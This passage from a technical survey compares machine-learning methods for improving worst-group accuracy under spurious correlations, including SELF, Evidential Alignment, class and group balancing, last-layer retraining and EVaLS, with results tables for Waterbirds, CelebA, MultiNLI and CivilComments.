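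These counts exclude the labels used for tuning. SELF chooses the selection size, the learning rate and the second model by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, which has group labels. LaBonte and colleagues report that a small fraction of those labels is enough, for example 1% (99 examples) on CelebA.

#### CivilComments and the errors of an early model

JTT assumes that an early-stopped model does badly on the worst group and that this group's accuracy rises with further training. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite. The worst group there is toxic comments that mention an identity, and validation accuracy on it fell as ERM training continued. The early model was therefore the less biased of the two. The versions of SELF also gave very different results on this dataset:

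| Selection of held-out comments | Worst group's share of the selection | Accuracy on the selection after fine-tuning | Worst-group accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7% | 91.1% | 80.5% |
| Highest loss, final model | 51% | 0.4% | 62.7% |
| Highest loss, early-stopped model | 37% | 1.1% | 65.8% |
| Disagreement between the two | 24% | 58.1% | 79.1% |

The final model's errors contained the largest share of the worst group but led to the lowest test accuracy, about the same as ERM's 63.8%. Finding the worst group was therefore not enough to improve on ERM. After fine-tuning, the last layer still misclassified about 99% of the comments selected by loss, and LaBonte and colleagues conclude that it could not fit them unless the features changed. Some of these comments may also be mislabelled, since selecting the highest losses tends to find labelling errors.

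The 51% is also weaker evidence of group information than it looks. In the validation data, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, so a selection of only toxic comments would be about 58% worst-group examples, regardless of what the model had learned about identities.

Disagreement avoids the failure of the loss-based selections. It did no better than random selection on this dataset, but beat it by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on CelebA and 5.7 on MultiNLI. Random selection is the fairest comparison because LaBonte and colleagues tuned it on group labels too. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining on the entire held-out set, without tuning, reached 73.7%, random SELF 80.2% and disagreement SELF 83.9%. So most of disagreement SELF's gain over class-balanced retraining came from light fine-tuning on a small selection with tuned settings, and the rest came from disagreement.

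Group balance doesn't explain the CelebA result either. Blond men made up about 2% of the examples selected by disagreement, compared with 1% of the held-out set and 25% of a balanced selection. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that disagreement identifies uncertain examples, which may be more useful for learning than the hardest ones.

MultiNLI doesn't fit that explanation well. Selecting examples by the early-stopped model's loss gave the highest worst-group accuracy there, 73.3%, even though the last layer fitted none of the selected examples. Fine-tuning can improve a decision boundary without moving it far enough to fit the examples that shifted it. But another table in the same paper lists 68% for the same method, so its advantage over selecting by disagreement is uncertain.

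### Evidential Alignment

A probability of 0.5 can mean that a network has strong evidence for both classes or none for either. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use this difference to look for examples on which a network relies too much on a spurious feature. In their method, the classifier outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of the K classes. From these amounts, it computes

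$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad \text{probability of class }k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

The α_k define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, and u is the uncertainty. With two classes and evidence of 9 for each, both probabilities are 0.5 and u is 0.1. With no evidence, both probabilities are still 0.5, but u is 1.

The method starts from an ordinary ERM network and then trains only the last layer, in two stages. The first stage teaches the layer to produce evidence, using a loss with one term for wrong predictions and another for unjustified evidence. The second stage retrains it with class-balanced sampling, a penalty for moving away from the first-stage parameters, as in AFR, and the weights

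$$w(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first-stage prediction is correct}\\ u(x) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The paper's pseudocode runs the first stage on the training set, but in the experiments both stages use the same half of the validation set.

Under the printed formula, a wrong prediction never gets more weight than a correct one, and a confident error gets the least. This is because evidence can't be negative, so S is at least K and u is at most 1. The formula doesn't match Ye and colleagues' description of these weights as giving more importance to misclassified examples in proportion to their uncertainty.

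Suppose the network outputs evidence of 8 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird" on an image of a waterbird on land. The correct class gets a probability of 0.1, u is 0.2, and the image gets a fifth of the weight of a correctly classified one. AFR with γ = 4 would give the image about 25 times the weight of a waterbird image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9.

The code may differ from the formula, or the improvement may come from other parts of the method. The published ablations don't show which explanation is right. On CelebA, they vary the class balancing and the two penalties, and combining them works best, but they don't compare the uncertainty weights with equal weights.

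Evidential Alignment's worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 83.0% when it used only a tenth of the validation set, a subset with about 13 waterbirds on land. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and gender, it reached 73.6%, compared with 72.7% for DFR and 72.4% for AFR, but these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

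### What each method updates and which labels it uses

All of these methods first train the whole network with ERM, which needs class labels for the training set, and afterwards change only the last layer. They differ in the data and labels for the later steps:

| Method | Data for retraining the last layer | Labels for retraining | Labels for model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 20% of the training set | Class | Class and group |
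| SELF, disagreement | Selected examples from half of the validation set | Class, for the selected examples only | Class and group |
| GradTune | Held-out examples with large gradients | Class | No group labels |
| Evidential Alignment | Half of the validation set, in both stages | Class | Class |
| CROIS | Half of the validation set, or part of the training set | Class and group | Class and group |
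| DFR | Half of the validation set | Class and group | Class and group |

The next table gives worst-group accuracies, with CROIS retrained on validation data. For CivilComments, the brackets show how many groups the evaluation used. Scores for 16 groups aren't comparable with scores for four merged groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% (16) |
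| ERM, LaBonte and colleagues | 72.4% | 44.1% | 67.4% | 63.8% (4) |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% (16) |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% (4) |
| SELF, disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% (4) |
| Evidential Alignment | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% (4) |
| CROIS | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% (16) |
| DFR, LaBonte and colleagues | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% (4) |

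In the Waterbirds column, methods that retrain on validation images have an advantage, because half of those images show a bird against the other type's background. Retraining on even a random selection of them gave 91.1%. AFR's 90.4% is better evidence of how well its substitute for group labels works, because its held-out images have the same skew as the training set.

CelebA is a better test of all the methods because its validation set has almost the same mix of groups as its training set. The three methods that retrain without group labels reached between 82.0% and 84.4%, and the two that retrain with them reached 87.0% and 88.5%. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore doesn't require retraining with group labels, though AFR and SELF used them to choose their settings.

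On MultiNLI, Evidential Alignment and AFR outperformed this version of DFR even though they retrained without group labels. CROIS outperformed all three, so the way a method uses group labels can evidently matter as much as having them.

The Evidential Alignment paper compares scores from the two versions of CivilComments. Its method gets 80.2% with the groups merged into four, while AFR's 68.7% and JTT's 69.3% are for the unmerged groups, so much of the difference may come from the merging. SELF and DFR, which LaBonte and colleagues also scored on four groups, are within two points of Evidential Alignment.

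## How much of the gain comes from class and group balance

On all four datasets in the SELF experiments, retraining the last layer on a random, class-balanced selection of held-out examples came within 6 points of retraining on examples selected by disagreement. AFR with γ = 0 is class-balanced retraining. Class balance may therefore account for much of these methods' gains.

### What class balancing does to the groups

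Balancing the classes leaves the mix of groups within each class unchanged, so on Waterbirds the background still matches the bird in 95% of images.

Class balancing changes the ratio of the classes on each background. The training set has 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land, and class balancing reduces this to 19. On water, it raises the number of waterbirds per landbird from 5.7 to 19. Waterbirds on land should therefore become easier to classify and landbirds on water harder. ERM does about equally badly on both groups, so there is little to gain overall.

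Balancing the classes can help more on CelebA, where it reduces the number of non-blond men per blond man from 48 to 8.4. But it also makes gender more useful to the classifier. In the original data, "not blond" is the best guess for both men and women. With equal classes, guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores gender.

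These shares, calculated from the group counts, show how far class balancing goes towards equal groups:

| | Smallest group, original data | Smallest group, equal classes | Each group, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| CivilComments (merged groups) | 4.7% | 18.9% | 25% |

On CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups too. On MultiNLI it does nothing, because the classes are already equal.

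### Dropping, resampling and reweighting

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, distinguish three ways to balance classes:

- Dropping removes random examples of the larger classes once, before training, until all classes are the same size.
- Resampling keeps every example but draws each training batch so that all classes are equally likely.
- Reweighting keeps the ordinary batches and multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.3 on Waterbirds and 5.7 on CelebA.

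Papers use different names for these methods, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues call resampling "reweighting". Resampling and reweighting are equivalent on average. Dropping examples gives the same expected proportions but leaves fewer distinct examples. On Waterbirds, dropping leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Resampling keeps all 184 and shows the network each waterbird 3.3 times as often as each landbird.

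The difference can affect the final classifier. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. For labels y = ±1, it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\;\text{ for every example } i$$

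The examples' weights don't appear in this problem. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting therefore doesn't affect the final classifier unless training includes something like early stopping or a penalty. Dropping examples removes constraints, so it can change the solution even without regularisation.

### Simple balancing compared with JTT and group DRO

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with JTT and group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test sets:

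| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Equal classes, dropping | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Equal classes, resampling | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal groups, dropping | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Equal groups, resampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
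| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Class-balanced resampling beat JTT by 2.1 points on average, took about half as long per epoch and had two fewer settings to tune. However, this much tuning also raised ERM to 79.7% on CelebA, from 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which left little room for other methods to improve on it. Among the methods that train without group labels, the only statistically significant difference was that dropping did poorly on CivilComments. The experiment therefore shows no detectable advantage for JTT over class balancing, but it doesn't establish that balancing is better.

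Discarding Waterbirds training images until the groups are equal in size leaves only 224 of the 4,795, with 56 in each group. A network trained on this subset did at least as well as one trained with group DRO on the full set. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data. ImageNet pretraining probably helps, since pretrained features alone are nearly enough for Waterbirds.

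The results also agree with the argument about linear classifiers. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only models without early stopping or strong weight decay, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group resampling but only 1.5 points for group dropping.

### When class balancing harms ERM

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) used standard settings instead of searching extensively for better ones. They trained without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times the usual number of steps. When they balanced the classes by resampling or reweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than without class balancing.

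They believe that the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men. A synthetic example from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues shows how this can happen. They used ERM to train a linear classifier on a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The classifier used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and the noise to memorise the rest. Once a model has memorised the minority examples, showing them more often does little to help it learn the core feature.

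Early stopping prevents much of the collapse, perhaps because it makes resampling more like dropping examples. One epoch of class-balanced resampling on CelebA uses only about 44% of the non-blond images, but uses each blond image 3.4 times on average.

According to the 2024 paper, the collapse also explains why LaBonte and colleagues (2023), who had balanced the classes by resampling, saw worst-group accuracy fall during training on CelebA and CivilComments, contrary to what JTT assumes.

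Dropping examples from the larger class harmed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where that class contains a small minority group, landbirds on water, and dropping removes more than two thirds of that group. It worked best on CelebA, because it keeps every blond man and the non-blond class is almost evenly split between men and women. Someone without group labels may not know whether their larger class contains a small minority group.

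Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against balancing classes by dropping examples for a similar reason: it may remove the few examples of the worst group. This explanation fits Waterbirds but not their 51.2% on CivilComments, where dropping examples keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity.

As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues (2024) propose mixture balancing, which drops examples until the classes reach an intermediate ratio and then resamples to make them equal. With a 2:1 ratio on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water remain, and training uses each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, against 79.9% for resampling alone. Mixture balancing was also the best method on CivilComments, reaching 77.6% with a 3:1 ratio, but on CelebA it did not beat dropping, which reached 74.1%.

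The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger networks help. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with network size when the method was suitable, but stayed flat or fell with the wrong method or without class balancing.

Balancing the classes does not remove every difference between groups. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) compared how widely the representations of the groups within each class spread in their direction of greatest variation. The minority group's spread was at least as large as the majority group's in every case except one training run on CelebA. The class with the larger imbalance in spread usually had the larger accuracy gap between its groups, but this correlation doesn't show that the imbalance causes the gap.

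### Class-balanced last-layer retraining and the "free lunch"

Class-balanced last-layer retraining applies the same idea to the held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) trained a network with ERM, then retrained its last layer on half of the validation set, sampling the classes equally. This requires no group labels and, in their experiments, no tuning. For the last row, they instead split the training set, using 95% for class-balanced ERM and 5% for retraining.

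| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no balancing | 72.4% | 44.1% | 67.4% | 63.8% |
| ERM, equal classes | 72.6% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Last layer retrained, equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
| Training set split 95/5, equal classes | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 80.7% |

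Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy. Retraining without class balancing reached 76%, the same as ordinary ERM with no retraining. Retraining without balancing improved on ERM only on Waterbirds, where half of the held-out birds appear against the other type's background.

How much class balancing helps depends on the group shares in each dataset. Class-balanced retraining almost matched DFR on CivilComments, where balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. It fell 13 points short of DFR on CelebA, and on MultiNLI it did no better than unbalanced retraining.

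LaBonte and colleagues (2023) also kept the classes in the held-out data balanced while varying the size of the worst group. On CelebA, they began with 92 examples from each group and replaced blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with about two. On CivilComments, reducing the worst group to 2.5% of its original size lowered worst-group accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.3%. Class balance thus accounts for nearly all of the gain on CivilComments but less than half of it on CelebA.

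LaBonte and colleagues found that splitting the training set raised worst-group accuracy without additional data or annotations, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. They called this a "free lunch". They describe the improvement over class-balanced ERM as up to 17%, although their detailed results show a gain of 20.5 points on CivilComments. Accuracy rose by 7.8 points on CelebA, did not improve on Waterbirds, and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI.

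Using held-out data seems to matter. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on images and comments already used to train the network, worst-group accuracy was 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments, hardly better than before retraining. They left open why a held-out set with the same imbalance helps.

### Neural collapse and the maximum margin

Hill and colleagues first considered an explanation based on neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer could become biased towards them. Held-out examples don't collapse, so gradient descent on their representations might find a maximum-margin classifier that relies less on the spurious feature.

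The last step had some theoretical support. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that, for maximum-margin classifiers, dropping data to equalise the groups can reduce worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. According to Hill and colleagues, the paper also shows that, under certain conditions on the tails, the maximum-margin classifier approaches the one with the best worst-group accuracy as the amount of data grows.

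Hill and colleagues tested each part of the explanation and rejected it. To measure neural collapse, they compared the variation within classes with the variation between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of those averages, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse. The value is zero under complete collapse. An exact calculation for Waterbirds would take about 150 GiB of memory in their set-up, so they estimated the trace using random vectors.

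The value fell in the first few epochs and then stayed fairly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and the training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other.

This test may have missed some collapse. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for a ResNet-50, which is 49 times the 2,048 that its last layer normally receives, so they seem to have measured the network's output at 49 positions in the image, before the network averages over them. The averages could collapse even if the outputs at individual positions did not.

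The tests of the margin don't depend on this. Hill and colleagues compared each group's test accuracy with its minimum margin, the smallest score by which the classifier gets any of that group's held-out examples right. The correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI, and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments, so a larger margin did not reliably mean higher accuracy.

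The retrained layer also didn't get close to the maximum-margin solution, even after ten times the usual number of steps. This is unsurprising, because the theoretical bound on its distance from that solution after t steps shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}$$

Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this by about a fifth. Ordinary last-layer retraining doesn't reach the maximum-margin classifier.

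### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the groups in the held-out set are better balanced than those in the training set. They varied the group ratio (the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group) independently in each set, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on the held-out data as well.

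Retraining the last layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and reduced it when the ratio was lower. The retrained network also had about the same worst-group accuracy as an ERM network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's group ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The experiment changes the group ratio directly, so it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of published methods.

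Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and of retraining. Over the five held-out ratios, the correlations average 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.74 on CelebA, 0.80 on MultiNLI and above 0.99 on CivilComments. One of the CelebA coefficients is only 0.35.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracies themselves because they measure whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they are at the same level. Hill and colleagues also list one coefficient for each held-out ratio. If each coefficient is computed with that ratio fixed while the training ratio varies, a high value means that retraining still benefits from better balance in the first stage, which would limit the claim that the held-out set alone determines the result.

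The explanation also held when the datasets kept their original group proportions. When neither stage used class balancing, retraining the last layer was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets, allowing for variation between runs.

### What this means for AFR and class-balanced retraining

On this account, the "free lunch" came partly from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) used resampling for ERM, which performs badly on CelebA and CivilComments after long training, so retraining had a lot of room to improve the results. With a better form of balancing, ERM reached 74.1% on CelebA and 77.6% on CivilComments in the 2024 experiments. Splitting the training set gave similar results, 74.1% and 80.7%, although the CelebA networks had different architectures.

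A weak baseline explains only part of the gain on CelebA, however. When LaBonte and colleagues (2023) started from ERM without class balancing, class-balanced retraining still raised worst-group accuracy to 71.1%. Most of that gain comes from balancing the classes, which ERM can also do.

AFR is more directly connected to group balance, because its weights bring the held-out groups closer to equal shares of the total weight. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group balancing. They think that AFR works because its weights approximate group labels, and that retraining the last layer has no special tendency to remove spurious features.

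Class-balanced retraining still has a practical advantage, because it can match the best class-balanced ERM even when the first stage used a poor method. Hill and colleagues found this when they combined four ways of training the network (no class balancing, dropping, resampling and reweighting) with the same four ways of retraining its last layer. On CelebA, for example, ERM with reweighting did very badly, but retraining its last layer brought it level with ERM with dropping, within the variation between runs.

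Retraining only the last layer can correct an existing network without repeating the compute-intensive first stage of training. Any method for improving group balance then has to handle only a small held-out set. The last layer is also less prone to the collapse that affects full training, because the representation stays fixed.

In three cases, retraining beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may have mattered. But with so many combinations and only three runs of each, a few differences of this size could be due to chance.

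The balancing method can still matter when group labels are available. On CelebA, DFR worked better with dropping examples than with resampling or reweighting, regardless of how the first stage was balanced. When Hill and colleagues trained the whole network on balanced groups, resampling and reweighting led to the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments as they do when used to balance classes.

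### MultiNLI and the limit set by DFR

If the gain from retraining depends on how close the groups are to equal in size, a method that has to guess the groups should do no better than DFR, which makes them exactly equal. Hill and colleagues therefore conclude that DFR probably sets an upper bound on how well last-layer retraining can do without group labels. This assumes that equal groups are best, which is not true of MultiNLI.

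In the experiment with controlled ratios, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. The total amount of data was the same at every ratio, so the fall can't be due to a smaller dataset. Hill and colleagues explain it by citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best weights on this dataset give the majority groups more than an equal share.

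Balancing the groups changes more than the spurious correlation. Only 7.1% of MultiNLI's training examples contain a negation word, but balancing all six groups gives these examples half of the total weight. The correlation can be removed without this change. Keeping every example without a negation word, and 1,521 examples of each class with one, would make the classes equally common among examples with a negation word while keeping 95% of the data. Dropping examples until all six groups are the same size keeps only 4.4%.

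Group DRO beats group balancing by more than 8 points on this dataset, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give a similar reason. The correlation is mild and affects few examples, so strict balancing hurts more than it helps, while group DRO can adjust its weights to each group's loss.

Retraining may also do poorly on MultiNLI partly because there is too little training data. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) suggest that holding data out helps only if ERM can do almost as well without that data. On MultiNLI, adding half of the validation set to the training data raised class-balanced ERM from 67.4% to 69.2%, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

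The proposed bound failed on MultiNLI, where AFR and Evidential Alignment both outperformed the version of DFR that LaBonte and colleagues (2023) tested. It has held on CelebA, but group balance doesn't explain every difference between methods there, because SELF improved on class-balanced retraining even though the data it selected included very few blond men.

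## Choosing hyperparameters when no group labels exist

JTT, AFR and SELF fit a model's parameters without group labels, but researchers still used group labels to choose the hyperparameters. If nobody knows the spurious feature, nobody can label the groups in the validation set, so researchers have to choose hyperparameters using some other score.

### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test sets:

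| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ERM, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy.

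Average accuracy is a poor guide on CelebA because blond men make up only 0.9% of the images. If they are the worst group under both kinds of tuning, JTT's 40.5-point gain on them adds only about 0.35 points to average accuracy. A setting that achieves this gain still looks like a bad choice if losses on the other groups lower the average by more than that.

Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty on large parameters and longer training. JTT uses the same penalty for its reference model and its final model, so a weak penalty harms both. The reference model can fit more of the minority examples, which removes them from the error set, and the final model can memorise the ones that remain. Tuning the upweight factor λ for average accuracy causes a similar problem. It favours a small λ, because upweighting tends to lower accuracy on the majority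 groups, which dominate the average.

The penalty doesn't explain every case. Learning from Failure already used the weakest penalty available for Waterbirds when tuned for the worst group, so its 34-point drop must have another cause, such as the stopping time or the constant q in its loss.

The Waterbirds figures also depend on how the average weights each group. Liu and colleagues' average test accuracy of 97.3% for ERM matches its four group accuracies only if each group is weighted by its share of the training set. If they computed the validation average the same way, they needed group labels even to calculate it. A plain average over the validation images would have been a better guide, because half of those birds appear against the other type's background. With the same group accuracies as on the test set, ERM would average about 86% on the validation set, while JTT would average at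 least 86.7%, its worst-group accuracy.

### How few labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on smaller parts of the validation sets:

| Share of validation set used | All | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy dropped when settings were chosen with one twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set, although *Just Train Twice* places the drop on CelebA in its caption. That subset has about 60 images, of which about seven are waterbirds on land. Each of those seven changes the group's measured accuracy by about 14 points, so the choice of settings depends partly on luck. Accuracy held up with one twentieth of the CelebA set, even though its 993 images include only eight or nine blond men, which is hardly better.

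The small number of candidates may explain this. For CelebA, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty, taken from Sagawa and colleagues, who worked with group labels. They also tried two stopping times for the reference model, and tuned the upweight factor and the final model's stopping time. A noisy score can be enough to choose from a short list that already contains good options, but someone with a new dataset has no such list.

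The experiments with AFR and SELF likewise needed few group labels for tuning, so labelling effort is not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues point out that even a small labelled validation set requires someone to know the spurious correlation and define the groups, which can be difficult in practice.

### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is the model's lowest per-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found this criterion "surprisingly effective".

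Their formal scheme helps to show what the criterion can detect. They describe an input x by its core features and a set of attributes a, such as the background, and split the classifier's probability for a label into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third. Worst-class accuracy is mainly sensitive to class imbalance, and it is sensitive to the spurious correlation only if the validation set contains enough examples that go against it.

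Waterbirds shows how much this matters. The table compares the rule that uses only the background with the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, whose group accuracies on the test set stand in for those on validation data:

| | Background-only rule | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 72.6% |
| Worst-class accuracy, standard validation set | 50% | 84.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy, random sample of the training data | 95.0% | 95.1% |

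Worst-class accuracy easily separates the two classifiers on the standard validation set, but it cannot separate them on a random sample of the training data, which is what a user would normally have.

On CelebA, selecting hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy works largely as a form of class balancing. The ERM model correctly classified about 87% of blond people and 97% of the others, so a model that predicts "blond" more often can score higher on this criterion, and it will also classify more blond men correctly. But even perfect accuracy on blond men would raise the accuracy of the blond class by only 3 points.

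The datasets Yang and colleagues chose may favor worst-class accuracy as a selection criterion. They find class imbalance in seven of the 12, including three of the four with a spurious correlation. Selecting by worst-class accuracy relies on the worst group belonging to the class with the lowest accuracy and improving along with it. That is plausible for CelebA and CivilComments but not for MultiNLI, where the classes are equally common.

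### EVaLS

A more direct approach is to infer environments in the validation set and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst of them. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. Their method, Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), starts from a network trained with ERM and has five steps:

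1. Freeze everything except the last layer, and divide the validation set at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
2. Compute the network's loss on each example in the retraining part. In each class, keep the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest.
3. Retrain the last layer on these examples, with an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ on its weights.
4. Use EIIL to divide the selection part into two environments, then divide each by class, which gives four environments for a two-class task.
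5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for different values of k and λ, and keep the classifier with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

High-loss examples often come from minority groups and low-loss examples from majority groups, so taking examples from both extremes should bring the groups closer to equal size. On Waterbirds, k ranges from 20 to 60, so the last layer is trained on 80 to 240 images.

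#### Can the two tails balance the groups?

Ghaznavi and colleagues give a theoretical argument that they can. Within a class, they assume that the network's output before it becomes a probability follows one normal distribution for the minority group, with mean μ_min and standard deviation σ_min, and another for the majority group, with μ_maj and σ_maj. The minority share of the class is ε. If σ_min ≥ σ_maj, there are cut-offs for the two tails that make the groups equally large. If the minority's spread is smaller, the groups must be far enough apart, and one of the necessary conditions is

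$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\text{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\text{min}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\text{min}}^2)}-\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\text{min}}}\right)$$

In measurements on Waterbirds and CelebA, the minority group always had the larger spread, so suitable cut-offs exist. But the proof doesn't establish how many examples lie beyond them. It also allows tails of different sizes, while EVaLS takes k examples from each.

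The CelebA figures suggest that this matters. Among blond people, the output has a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 7.6 for men, and a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 6.5 for women. Men make up 5.7% of the class, so under the normal model the largest balanced selection contains less than 2% of the blond images, nearly all from the high-loss tail. The smallest k tried, 50, selects more than 3% of the blond images, and men would be at most about a quarter of those selected. The method therefore makes the groups much less unequal but does not balance them.

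On two of three datasets, taking the extremes still worked better than using errors. When Ghaznavi and colleagues instead selected misclassified examples and an equal number of random correctly classified ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.4% to 77.8% on Waterbirds and from 82.1% to 78.4% on UrbanCars. On CelebA it was 85.9%, about the same as with EVaLS (85.3%).

#### Results

UrbanCars, the third dataset, has two spurious features. The classifier must tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the label. The training and validation sets have group labels for only one of the two, while the test groups take both into account. EVaLS-GL is the same method with true group labels for model selection. These are the worst-group accuracies:

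| | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | Nothing | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS-GL | Selection | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| AFR | Selection | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| SELF | Selection | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| DFR | Retraining and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |

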